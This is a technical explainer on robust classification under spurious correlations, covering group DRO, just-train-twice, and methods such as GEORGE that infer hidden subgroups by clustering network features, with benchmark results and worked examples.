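# Inferring group labels by clustering representations and by spreading a few annotations

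## Why robust training needs group labels, and what to do when they are missing

A classifier can be accurate on average and still fail on a small part of its data. This often happens when some property of the input accompanies the right answer in most training examples but has nothing to do with it. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, an image dataset that isolates this problem. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, with 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A program that used only the background would get 95% of the training images right, but it would get every waterbird on land wrong. Real networks do not rely on the background completely, but a ResNet-50, a standard image network of the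 time, reached 97.3% average test accuracy with ordinary training and only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background.

The background here is a *spurious attribute*: a property that correlates with the class in the training data but does not define it. Write each example as an input $x$ with a class label $y$ and an attribute $a$. A *group* is then a pair $g = (y, a)$, so Waterbirds has four groups, and the two mismatched pairs are its *minority groups*. Some datasets have no second attribute, and a group is simply a finer subclass inside one class, such as the digit 8 inside the class "five or more". The *worst-group accuracy* of a classifier $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, is

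$$\min_{g} \; P\big(f_\theta(x) = y \mid g\big).$$

Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). It minimizes the average of a loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$ and $L_g$ is their average loss. The right-hand form explains the failure. A group counts in proportion to its size, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land. A model that errs on all 56 gives up 1.2 points of average training accuracy.

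### Three ways to train when the groups are known

*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) replaces the average by a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

Sagawa and colleagues solve this with a running weight $q_g$ for each group. At every step the algorithm draws an example from some group $g$ and makes two updates:

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp\big(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta; x, y)\big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

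Between the two it rescales the weights to sum to one. The step sizes are $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$. A group's weight therefore grows exponentially with its loss. If $\eta_q = 0.01$ and the losses of two groups stay one unit apart, the weight of the worse group grows relative to the other by a factor of about 2.7 after 100 updates for each group, and nearly 150 after 500. In practice the loss of the worse group falls as its weight rises, and the weights settle.

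A large network can fit every training example, which makes every $L_g$ close to zero and the maximum uninformative. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, ERM and group DRO both ended at 41.1% worst-group accuracy under standard settings. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large parameters, which kept the network from fitting every example and left some training errors. Worst-group accuracy was then 37.8% for ERM and 86.7% for group DRO. A further correction adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant to tune, because the network overfits small groups more. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. Computing either the maximum or the correction requires knowing the group of every training example.

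*Reweighting* is simpler. It multiplies each example's loss by a weight proportional to $1/n_g$ or, to much the same effect, samples every group equally often. Subsampling discards data until all groups are as small as the smallest, which leaves only 224 images on Waterbirds, but it still performs well. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports an average worst-group accuracy over four benchmarks of 78.8% for subsampling, 80.5% for group DRO and 73.5% for ERM. It also reports that subsampling was stable over long training runs, whereas reweighting depended on stopping at the right moment.

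Reweighting falls short because its weights depend on a group's size and not its difficulty. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Sagawa and colleagues measured 64.8% for reweighting, 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO.

*Last-layer retraining* starts from a different diagnosis, that the problem is in the network's final layer. This linear layer makes a prediction from the *feature embedding*, a vector the network computes for each input. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took a network trained by ERM on Waterbirds and tested it on the same kind of birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The embedding evidently contained enough information to recognize the bird, but the final layer gave the background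 too much weight.

The remedy follows directly:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on all the data.
2. Throw away the final layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new final layer, by logistic regression, on a small set in which all groups are equally large.

In the balanced set the background no longer predicts the class, so weight on background features doesn't lower the loss, and the fit shifts to features of the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues drew ten random balanced subsets from the validation data, fitted a layer to each with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero, and averaged the results. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Only the small balanced set needs group labels, though the method works markedly better if the network has not already trained on that set.

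The method cannot restore information the embedding has lost. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. They instead refit the classifier on features selected from all layers, and report significant gains on several benchmarks.

### The benchmarks

Six datasets recur in research on inferred groups.

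| Dataset | Task | Groups | Rarest group in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Bird type × background (4) | 56 waterbirds on land, of 4,795 images |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Hair colour × gender (4) | 1,387 blond men, of 162,770 |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence entail another, contradict it, or neither? | Relation × negation word present or absent (6) | 1,521 entailments with negation, of 206,175 |
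| CivilComments, coarse version | Toxic comment or not | Toxicity × any demographic identity mentioned (4) | 12,731 toxic comments mentioning none, of 269,038 |
| U-MNIST | Handwritten digit below 5, or 5 and above | The ten digits | 234 eights, of 43,570 |
| U-CIFAR10 | Animal or vehicle | Ten object types | 204 airplanes, of 36,133 |

In Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a second attribute correlates with the class, but U-MNIST and U-CIFAR10 have no such attribute. Each merges the ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR10 into two and keeps only 5% of the training images from one original class, so the only difficulty is that class's rarity. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022; first version 2020) introduced U-MNIST. *BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) introduced U-CIFAR10 and is the source of the counts given here for both datasets.

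The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Idrissi et al. and Kirichenko et al. report the same four numbers but swap both bird type and background, so the 3,498 appear as waterbirds on water and the 56 as landbirds on water. Unlike in the training set, each bird type appears equally often on both backgrounds in the validation and test sets.

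A finer version of CivilComments pairs each of eight identities with toxic and non-toxic comments, which gives 16 overlapping groups. Group DRO cannot handle overlapping groups, so *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trained it on the four coarse groups and measured accuracy on the 16.

The ERM baseline varies between papers. With a pretrained ResNet-50, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 60.0% under the standard settings of Sagawa and colleagues, 72.6% in Liu and colleagues, 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues, and 85.5% in Idrissi and colleagues, who searched widely over training settings and picked the best by worst-group validation accuracy. Gains over ERM are therefore meaningful within a paper but much less so across papers.

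### When nobody has recorded the groups

Most datasets have class labels but no group labels, which take more work to collect. To annotate toxic comments by group, someone has to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler example, in which almost anyone can quickly sort cats from dogs but naming the breed takes time and specialized knowledge. Sometimes privacy prevents group labeling, and sometimes nobody knows beforehand which subclasses exist.

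Without group labels, one option is to minimize the loss on the worst subset of a given size, whatever that subset contains. Liu and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds and got 75.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 91.4% for group DRO with true labels. The method did worse because the hardest fifth of the images kept changing during training, and at some points it included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. Without some idea of what the groups are, the worst subset is mostly a mixture of unrelated hard examples.

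The alternative is a pipeline of two stages. It first gives every training example an *inferred group label* $\hat g_i$, and then runs one of the robust methods with $\hat g_i$ in place of the true label. With group DRO the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \max_{\hat g} L_{\hat g}(\theta).$$

The first stage is easier because the class label is always known. For an image labelled "waterbird", only the background has to be inferred.

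The first stage depends on what information is available. When there are no group labels at all, the usual approach is to cluster the feature embeddings within each class and treat every cluster as a group, as the GEORGE method of Sohoni and colleagues does. This works without naming the groups in advance, but the clusters may not match the groups that matter.

With a few group labels, the first stage becomes a prediction problem. There are $m$ examples with a known group, the *group-labelled set*, and a much larger number with only a class label. BARACK (Sohoni and colleagues) trains a group predictor on the $m$ examples and applies it to the rest. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does the same, but also uses the examples without group labels to train the predictor. Someone must know which attribute to annotate, and whether the annotation is worth the money depends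 on the size of $m$.

Error-based methods treat the training examples that an ordinary classifier gets wrong as if they were the minority, without using explicit groups. Just Train Twice (JTT), the best known of these methods and a common baseline, briefly trains an ERM model, collects the examples it misclassifies into an *error set*, and trains a second model on data that repeats each of those examples many times.

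JTT trains without group labels, but Liu and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set that had them. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, which is worse than their ERM model. Other methods said to need no group labels may still use them to choose settings, so such claims are worth checking.

### Measuring the quality of an inferred group

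Suppose a class has 1,000 waterbird images, 950 on water and 50 on land, and a clustering method splits it in two. The counts are invented.

| | On water | On land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 860 | 5 | 865 |
| Cluster B | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Whole class | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Cluster B is the natural candidate for "waterbirds on land". Its *precision*, the share of its members that belong to the true group, is 45 of 135, or 33%. Its *recall*, the share of the true group that it contains, is 45 of 50, or 90%. *Cluster purity* is the share of all examples that belong to the most common true group in their cluster. Images on water are the most common in both clusters, so purity is (860 + 90) / 1,000, or 95%.

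That 95% makes the clustering look better than it is. Leaving the class in one piece would also give a purity of 95%, since 950 of the 1,000 images are on water. If cluster B held only 5 images on water instead of 90, its precision would rise from 33% to 90%, but purity would rise only from 95% to 99%. When the group of interest is rare, purity barely measures how well the clusters isolate it, so precision and recall are needed.

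Neither recall nor precision needs to be close to perfect for the second stage to help. On Waterbirds, JTT's error set contained 49 of the 56 images of waterbirds on land, a recall of 87.5%. The set held roughly 257 images in total, so its precision was only 19.1%. That is still 16 times the group's 1.2% share of the training data, and the second model's worst-group accuracy was 14 points higher than ERM's.

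Liu and colleagues also found that it mattered how many images from each group the error set contained, but hardly mattered which ones. When they replaced every image in the set with a random one from the same true group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. It fell by 6 points when they removed all the waterbirds on water from the set. The spurious correlation holds for those images, but waterbirds are a rare class in the training data, and the error set had been compensating for that too.

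## Clustering each class's features to recover hidden subclasses

When nobody has labelled any groups, an ordinary classifier can help to find them. A network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds gets no information about backgrounds, yet its feature embeddings for waterbirds on land tend to lie apart from those for waterbirds on water. GEORGE, the method of Sohoni and colleagues, makes use of this in five steps:

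1. Train a network by ERM on the class labels.
2. Pass every training example through it and record the activations of the penultimate layer.
3. Compress these embeddings to one or two dimensions, for instance with UMAP, an algorithm that keeps neighbouring points close together.
4. Split the examples by class and cluster each class separately.
5. Train a new network of the same design with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

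Training twice makes the method take two to three times as long as ERM, which worried one of the NeurIPS reviewers. The clustering adds little time; on Waterbirds it took one minute, compared with about 90 minutes for each training run. Sohoni and colleagues cut the second run short and kept over 70% of the improvement on Waterbirds and CelebA, while taking 1.3 times as long as ERM in total.

Step 4 clusters each class on its own. The first network learned to separate the classes, so clustering all the data together would mostly recover the class labels. Clusters that mixed the classes would also be useless to group DRO. Suppose one cluster held every Waterbirds training image with a land background, and the network misclassified all 56 waterbirds in it but none of the 3,498 landbirds. The cluster's error rate would be only 1.6%, so group DRO would not raise its weight.

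*Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) describes a method that runs k-means on the raw pixels of a whole training set at once and names each cluster after the most common group among its few labelled members. The method recovered groups fairly well on coloured digits but less reliably on two more complex image datasets. Because it differs from GEORGE both in using pixels and in ignoring class, these results don't show which difference matters more.

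### Why hidden subclasses should be separable

A network predicts an image's class from the image's embedding alone. If two subclasses of a class had the same distribution of embeddings, the network would be equally accurate on both. An accuracy gap therefore implies that the two distributions differ, and a larger gap implies more separation.

Sohoni and colleagues illustrate this with a crude clustering that splits a class into the examples the network gets right and wrong. If two subclasses are equally common, and training accuracy is $u$ on the first and a lower $v$ on the second, then the first makes up $u/(u+v)$ of the correct examples and the second makes up $(1-v)/(2-u-v)$ of the errors. With $u = 0.9$ and $v = 0.6$, these shares are 60% and 80%, compared with 50% for both under a random split.

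Rarity weakens the effect. If the second subclass is a share $\alpha$ of its class, its share of the errors is

$$\frac{\alpha(1-v)}{\alpha(1-v) + (1-\alpha)(1-u)}.$$

With the same two accuracies and $\alpha = 5\%$, only 17% of the errors come from the rare subclass, though that is still more than three times its share of the class.

One weakness of the argument is that it relies on training accuracy. Once a network fits every training example, there is no accuracy gap between subclasses to exploit, however badly the network does on the rare subclass at test time. On Waterbirds and CelebA, Sohoni and colleagues clustered the embeddings of a heavily regularized network, which still makes some training errors.

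A simple model of the data can explain where accuracy gaps come from. Each example has several hidden binary attributes. These set the means of a vector of Gaussian features, and a fixed function turns the features into the observed input, such as an image. The class label depends on only some of the attributes, and the others create hidden subclasses. A network can do badly on a subclass for two reasons. The subclass may be inherently hard because it overlaps with another class, which no choice of groups will fix. Or it may just be rare, in which case training that uses the groups can help.

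A worked example shows how bad the second case can get. Two classes, $+1$ and $-1$, each have a common subclass and a rare one whose share is $\alpha$. Every subclass is a round Gaussian in the plane with standard deviation $\alpha$. A linear classifier predicts $+1$ if its score, a weighted sum of the two coordinates, is positive.

| Subclass | Share of its class | Mean | Score with weights (1, 1) | Score with weights (−1, 4) |
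|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class +1, common | $1-\alpha$ | (4, 4) | 8 | 12 |
| Class +1, rare | $\alpha$ | (−4, 2) | −2 | 12 |
| Class −1, common | $1-\alpha$ | (−4, −4) | −8 | −12 |
| Class −1, rare | $\alpha$ | (4, −2) | 2 | −12 |

The first coordinate depends only on the hidden attribute, so it is a spurious feature. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the ERM solution approaches the direction (1, 1), which gives the common subclasses the largest margin but puts both rare ones on the wrong side. Its worst-subclass accuracy is $O(\alpha)$, so it goes to zero. Group DRO learns the direction (−1, 4), and its worst-subclass accuracy is $1 - O(\alpha)$.

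The proof keeps the size of the weights below a fixed limit. Without this limit, logistic regression could lower its loss further by turning the weights towards a direction that fits all four subclasses and letting them grow.

### Finding clusters that are small

Small clusters matter most here, and standard algorithms are bad at finding them. Sohoni and colleagues first tried k-means and Gaussian mixtures, and saw on inspection that both often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones.

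K-means can miss a small cluster because it minimizes the total squared distance from the points to their cluster centres, and a small cluster contributes little to that total. Take a cloud of 950 points spread along a line with standard deviation 1, plus 50 points bunched together 4 units from the centre of that cloud. If k-means uses two clusters, isolating the 50 points leaves a total of about 950. Cutting the large cloud down the middle and adding the 50 points to the nearer half leaves about 809, so minimizing the total merges the small cluster with half of the large one. A Gaussian mixture can fail in a similar way when the large cloud isn't itself Gaussian, because a second component may improve the fit more by describing the shape of the cloud than by describing the 50 points.

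The remedy is *over-clustering*, which means asking for more clusters than seem necessary and then discarding the bad ones. To tell good from bad, Sohoni and colleagues use the silhouette score, a measure that Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1987. For a point $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other points in its cluster, and $b_i$ its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The score is

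$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}.$$

It is close to 1 for a point deep inside a tight and isolated cluster, about 0 for a point on the border between two, and negative for a point that seems to be in the wrong one. Computing it takes no group labels. The procedure for each class is:

1. Fit clusterings with 2 to 10 clusters and keep the one with the highest average silhouette score. Gaussian mixtures won most often, so Sohoni and colleagues used them on every dataset.
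2. Split each resulting cluster into five sub-clusters.
3. Promote a sub-cluster to a full cluster if its silhouette score is higher than the same points had before the split, and if it has at least a minimum number of members. Otherwise leave its points where they were.

An example with invented distances shows how the third step separates real clusters from accidental ones. Suppose a small, tight clump sits inside a large cluster. Its points are on average 4 units from the rest of that cluster and 6 from the next one, so their score is (6 − 4)/6, or 0.33. After the clump is split off, its points are on average 1 unit from each other and 4 from the old cluster, which is now the nearest. The score rises to 0.75, so the clump becomes a separate cluster. Now suppose the split takes an arbitrary slice of a uniform cloud. Before the split, the slice's points are on average 1.1 units from the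 rest of the cloud and 6 from the next cluster, for a score of 0.82. Afterwards, they are 0.7 units from each other and 1.1 from the rest of the cloud, so the score drops to 0.36 and the slice rejoins the cloud.

Clusters must meet a minimum size because very small groups make group DRO unstable. Small clusters can also consist of mislabelled examples, which are hard to tell from a rare subclass. When Sohoni and colleagues deliberately corrupted some class labels, GEORGE still beat ERM as long as it discarded small clusters and each class had fewer wrong labels than its smallest subclass had members. They didn't try this on Waterbirds, where the smallest group is about 1% of the data.

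One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Sohoni and colleagues found the clustering step "somewhat intricate" and asked how much the results depended on its details. An experiment on U-MNIST tested one such detail, the number of clusters, by fixing it in advance. With 2, 5, 10, 25 and 100 clusters per class, worst-subclass accuracy was 95.0%, 96.3%, 95.9%, 94.4% and 90.8%. The automatic procedure reached 95.7%, no better than fixing the number at five or ten. Five is the true number of digits in each class, which a user would not normally know. The results also suggest that moderate errors in the number of clusters do little harm.

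For Waterbirds and CelebA most of this machinery was switched off. There, Sohoni and colleagues replaced UMAP with what they call the *loss component*, the part of the embedding that is perpendicular to the decision boundary. If the network's prediction depends on the sign of $w^\top h + w_0$, where $h$ is the embedding and $w$ and $w_0$ are the parameters of the final layer, this amounts to a single number per example:

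$$\frac{w^\top h + w_0}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

On Waterbirds, clustering examples by their signed distance from the decision boundary gave much better silhouette scores and worst-group accuracy than using UMAP. Sohoni and colleagues left out over-clustering because it produced odd splits on this one-dimensional data. On the two benchmarks with a spurious attribute, GEORGE therefore cut each class into intervals along one line, and the lowest interval contained roughly the examples that the first network got wrong. This is close to how JTT uses its error set. Sohoni and colleagues call it "a crude but effective heuristic", and it relies on the rare group being the one with the errors.

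### What the theory guarantees

The theoretical case for GEORGE starts from a version that doesn't assign examples to clusters outright. Let $c$ be a subclass and $y_c$ its class. Each example $x$ of class $y_c$ gets the weight

$$\omega(x, c) = \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid y_c)},$$

which is large when $x$ looks typical of the subclass. The weighted average loss over the class then equals the subclass's true loss in expectation, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples. So it is possible to estimate the loss of a subclass accurately without knowing which examples belong to it, provided that the two densities are known.

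Theorem 1 covers the case where the densities have to be estimated too. Let $\hat f$ be the classifier that minimizes the largest estimated subclass loss, and $L_c(f)$ the true loss of a classifier $f$ on subclass $c$. With high probability,

$$\max_c L_c(\hat f) - \min_f \max_c L_c(f) \le \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{1/n}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Training with the true subclass labels has the same rate, so under the theorem's assumptions the missing labels cost nothing as far as the rate is concerned. Apart from technical conditions on the loss and the model, those assumptions compare with practice as follows.

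| Theorem 1 | GEORGE as used |
|---|---|
| Each subclass is a distinct Gaussian | The shapes are unknown |
| The true feature space is available | The features come from a network trained on coarse labels |
| The number of subclasses is known | The silhouette score picks the number |
| Each example counts towards every subclass of its class, by weight | Each example belongs to one cluster |
| Different examples serve for finding subclasses and for training | The same examples serve for both |

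The constants hidden in the bound also matter for rare groups. In one step of the proof, if the density estimates are off by $\epsilon$ in total variation (a distance between distributions that runs from 0 to 1), the estimated loss of a subclass can be off by up to $3M\epsilon/\pi_{\min}$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\pi_{\min}$ is the share of the rarest subclass. Waterbirds on land are the rarest subclass, with 56 of 4,795 examples, so $\pi_{\min}$ is 1.2% and the error can reach about $257M\epsilon$. The bound is useless unless $\epsilon$ is below 0.4%, and 4,795 examples are too few to estimate the density of image embeddings that accurately.

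The reviewer who questioned the clustering step also doubted that the theory mattered in practice, and asked for a demonstration of the predicted convergence. The revised paper includes one on synthetic three-dimensional Gaussian data, where the error shrank like $n^{-0.51}$. This confirms the first result, which is for known densities, but it doesn't test the theory on images. The theorem is best read as explaining why clusters could be enough in principle.

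### Results on the benchmarks

The next table gives worst-subclass accuracy in percent, with 95% confidence intervals. The group DRO figure for Waterbirds comes from the 2020 conference version of the paper by Sohoni and colleagues, and the other figures come from the revised version.

| Dataset | ERM | GEORGE | Group DRO, true labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3 ± 1.6 | 76.2 ± 2.0 | 90.7 ± 0.4 | 47% |
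| U-MNIST | 93.9 ± 0.6 | 95.7 ± 0.6 | 96.8 ± 0.4 | 62% |
| CelebA | 40.3 ± 2.3 | 53.7 ± 1.3 | 89.3 ± 0.9 | 27% |

GEORGE improves on ERM in all three cases while lowering average accuracy by less than two points. But it does much worse than training with true labels on Waterbirds and CelebA, the two datasets with a spurious attribute.

Much of GEORGE's 13-point gain on CelebA may come from balancing the classes, because GEORGE compared poorly there with two baselines that involve no clustering. One was group DRO with the two classes as its groups, and the other was group DRO with random groups inside each class. Both push the network to do equally well on non-blond faces and on blond faces, the rarer class. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that the CelebA clusters matched the true groups badly. This was mainly due to the features, since clustering embeddings from a large pretrained network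 nearly closed the gap.

The reviewers also objected that every task had only two classes, with one or two subclasses of interest. Later evidence on this is encouraging. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) lists published results for a task with five classes of digits, where 99.5% of the training images have the usual colour for their class. Worst-group accuracy is 0.0% for ERM, 76.4% for GEORGE and 78.5% for group DRO with true labels. However, colour is about the easiest attribute to recover by clustering.

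### What training on coarse labels does to subclasses

Long training could in principle destroy the structure that GEORGE needs. In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described *neural collapse*: after a network reaches zero training error, further training draws the embeddings of each class towards a single point. One common measure of this is

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

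where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of embeddings around their class mean, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. During training the measure goes towards zero. If it got all the way there, every class would be a point and there would be nothing to cluster.

In practice a little variation remains within each class, and it can be enough to recover the subclasses. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until it showed neural collapse. Then they compressed each pair's embeddings to two dimensions, split them into two clusters with k-means, and trained a linear classifier on the ten recovered labels. The classifier reached over 93% accuracy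 on the original ten-class test set, about the same as a network trained on all ten original labels. The clusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs of training.

The variation that survives within a class is tiny compared with the distances between classes, but this doesn't hinder an algorithm that clusters one class at a time. An accuracy gap between subclasses is sufficient for some separation but not necessary, since Yang and colleagues also found separation between subclasses on which the network did equally well. They proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on four Gaussian clusters that share two labels. After training, two examples from the same cluster have much closer representations than two examples from different clusters with the same label. The proof requires far more input dimensions than training examples.

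However, arbitrary pairs are an easy case. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on the 20 natural superclasses of CIFAR-100, it separated some subclasses but not others. Bicycles and motorcycles overlapped but stayed separate from buses and trains, and crabs overlapped with lobsters. Subclasses separated much better in random superclasses made from the same images.

In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) studied the same question on larger images. They used BREEDS, a part of ImageNet arranged into superclasses whose members look somewhat alike. In one experiment they trained networks on 13 superclasses of four subclasses each, clustered the features within each superclass, and measured how well the clusters matched the true subclasses. Agreement was low, though better than chance. When they reassigned the subclasses to superclasses at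 random and retrained, agreement rose sharply. They attribute this to the network being able to recognize a natural superclass from features its members share, whereas a class of unrelated things forces it to learn separate features for each.

This makes the standard benchmarks look favourable to clustering. U-MNIST groups digits that share no particular shape, and Waterbirds places its birds on very different backgrounds. A rare breed of dog among other dogs would be harder to find. The argument from accuracy partly addresses this, because a network whose embeddings don't distinguish two breeds at all must also perform equally well on both. Clustering fails when the embeddings differ enough to cause extra errors but not enough to form clusters.

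Nguyen and Kornblith found that clusters from separate training runs matched the true subclasses about equally well, but the runs agreed poorly with each other on which images went together, except in the last layers of networks trained on random superclasses. A cluster from a single run on natural classes may therefore be an accident of that run. They also found that the last layers gave the best clusters in a ResNet-50, but in VGG-16, an older design, the best layer was the first of its three fully connected ones. This may be why Yang and colleagues, who looked only at the last layer before the output, found no subclass structure in VGG. In the same experiments, a vision transformer gave worse clusters than the ResNet. On U-MNIST, Sohoni and colleagues saw clear clusters in a small convolutional network and much less separation in a fully connected one.

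### Later variants

Recent methods still split each class, as GEORGE did in 2020, but on a different signal. Garg and colleagues use the network's errors instead of clustering. Their network starts with one output per class. After a round of training, each class splits into an "easy" branch for the examples the network got right and a "hard" branch for the rest, and these branches become the labels for the next round. The network keeps this tree of branches after training, so every prediction includes a guess at the group.

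They support this with a calculation much like the one for accuracy gaps. Suppose the first round learns to predict the spurious attribute with error rate $\epsilon$, and the attribute agrees with the class in a share $\rho$ of examples. The minority groups' share of the errors is then

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

For Waterbirds, with $\rho = 0.95$ and an assumed $\epsilon = 0.02$, this comes to 72%. The measured split was less clean, with 82% of landbirds on water in the hard landbird branch and 92% of landbirds on land in the easy one. If the other 8% of landbirds on land went to the hard branch, minority images would make up only about 36% of that branch.

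The tree still reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA without any group labels, far above GEORGE on both. GEORGE did better on U-MNIST, with 95.7% against the tree's 93.7%, although the tree's result varied a lot between runs. The rare digit in U-MNIST has no spurious attribute, so errors are less useful for identifying it and the shape of the feature space is more useful. Garg and colleagues also list ExMap, a 2024 method that clusters heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction. It scores 92.5% on Waterbirds, 84.4% on CelebA and 96.7% on U-MNIST, the highest of these methods on Waterbirds and U-MNIST. Many of these figures come from different papers with different training settings, so small differences between them mean little.

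*ProME* (2026) stays closer to the loss component. It represents each class by a prototype vector and compares an example's similarity to its own class's prototype with its similarity to the closest other prototype. The resulting margin is a single number per example, regardless of the number of classes, and ProME uses it to form groups. It then refits the last layer on validation data with true group labels, so it still requires some annotation.

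*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) still uses plain clustering, here on tables of data. It rescales each coordinate of the embeddings from TabPFN, a pretrained network for tabular data, and then clusters each class separately. The main experiments use ordinary k-means, with a Gaussian mixture as an alternative.

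## Which representation to cluster

No clustering algorithm can separate two groups whose representations overlap, so the choice of features can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Sohoni and colleagues showed this on CelebA by running GEORGE on two sets of features.

### Task-trained and pretrained features

The first set came from a ResNet-50 trained to tell blond faces from non-blond ones. As on Waterbirds, GEORGE reduced these features to the one-dimensional loss component. The second set came from BiT ("Big Transfer"), a ResNet-50 pretrained on a huge collection of general images. Sohoni and colleagues applied k-means directly to BiT's 2,048-dimensional embeddings, without training it on hair colour.

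| CelebA | Task-trained features | BiT embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the best cluster for blond men | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| Recall of that cluster | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Worst-group accuracy after group DRO | 53.7% | 87.3% |

Group DRO with true labels reaches 89.3%, so the BiT clusters were almost as useful as real annotations.

The training set has 1,387 blond men and 22,880 blond women. Given the precision and recall in the table, the task-trained cluster held about 1,200 men and 7,500 women, and the BiT cluster about 940 men and 70 women. The task-trained cluster contained about a third of all blond women, so it is more a cluster of faces that are hard to recognize as blond than a cluster of blond men. Its average loss mostly reflects the women in it, so group DRO could lower that loss without improving much on the men.

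The likely reason is that the hair-colour network uses a male face as evidence against "blond", just as it uses darkish hair or poor lighting. The loss component combines all this evidence into one number, so no threshold on it can separate a man from a woman with darkish hair. BiT was not trained to classify hair colour. Gender affects much of a portrait, including hair length, beard and clothing, so it is probably one of the main differences among BiT's embeddings of faces. Among the non-blond faces, about half of which are men, the BiT clusters separated men from women with roughly 95% accuracy.

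As with JTT's error set, though, low precision doesn't always prevent high worst-group accuracy. Garg and colleagues' tree sent 73% of blond men to the "hard" branch for blond faces and 74% of blond women to the "easy" one. If all the other blond women went to the hard branch, only about 15% of its blond faces were men, yet the tree reached 86.1% worst-group accuracy. The BiT experiment shows how much the features matter when the second stage is GEORGE's group DRO, but other training methods can work with clusters that are just as impure.

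On the other datasets, BiT did worse than task-trained features in precision, recall and final accuracy. On U-MNIST, the eights never formed their own cluster. Sohoni and colleagues conclude that these tasks need the task-specific information in a network trained on them. This makes sense for digits, because a network that must put 8 in one class and 3 in the other has to learn how their shapes differ, whereas BiT's training on general photographs hardly requires this.

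Clustering a general embedding probably fails on Waterbirds for another reason. The embedding encodes many properties of an image, and k-means splits the data along whichever vary most. Waterbirds images vary in species and pose as well as background, and the land backgrounds include bamboo and broadleaf forest. A network trained on the two classes discards much of this variation but keeps the difference between land and water backgrounds, because it predicts the class.

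### Self-supervised features

A self-supervised network learns from images without any labels. MoCo, a common method of this kind, trains a network to give two altered versions of the same image similar embeddings, and different images different ones. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) use such features to infer the spurious attribute. Their method, uLA, doesn't cluster:

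1. Train a network with MoCo on the training images and freeze it.
2. Fit a linear classifier on its features to predict the class.
3. Treat this classifier's predictions as a proxy for the spurious attribute.
4. Starting from the same pretrained network, train the final model with a correction based on the proxy.

The third step works if the simple classifier relies on the spurious attribute. On Waterbirds, it would predict "waterbird" for most images with water in them, so its prediction would reveal the background. A linear classifier on frozen features has too little capacity to memorize the exceptions. A full network trained on the labels can fit every training example, in which case its predictions only reproduce the class labels.

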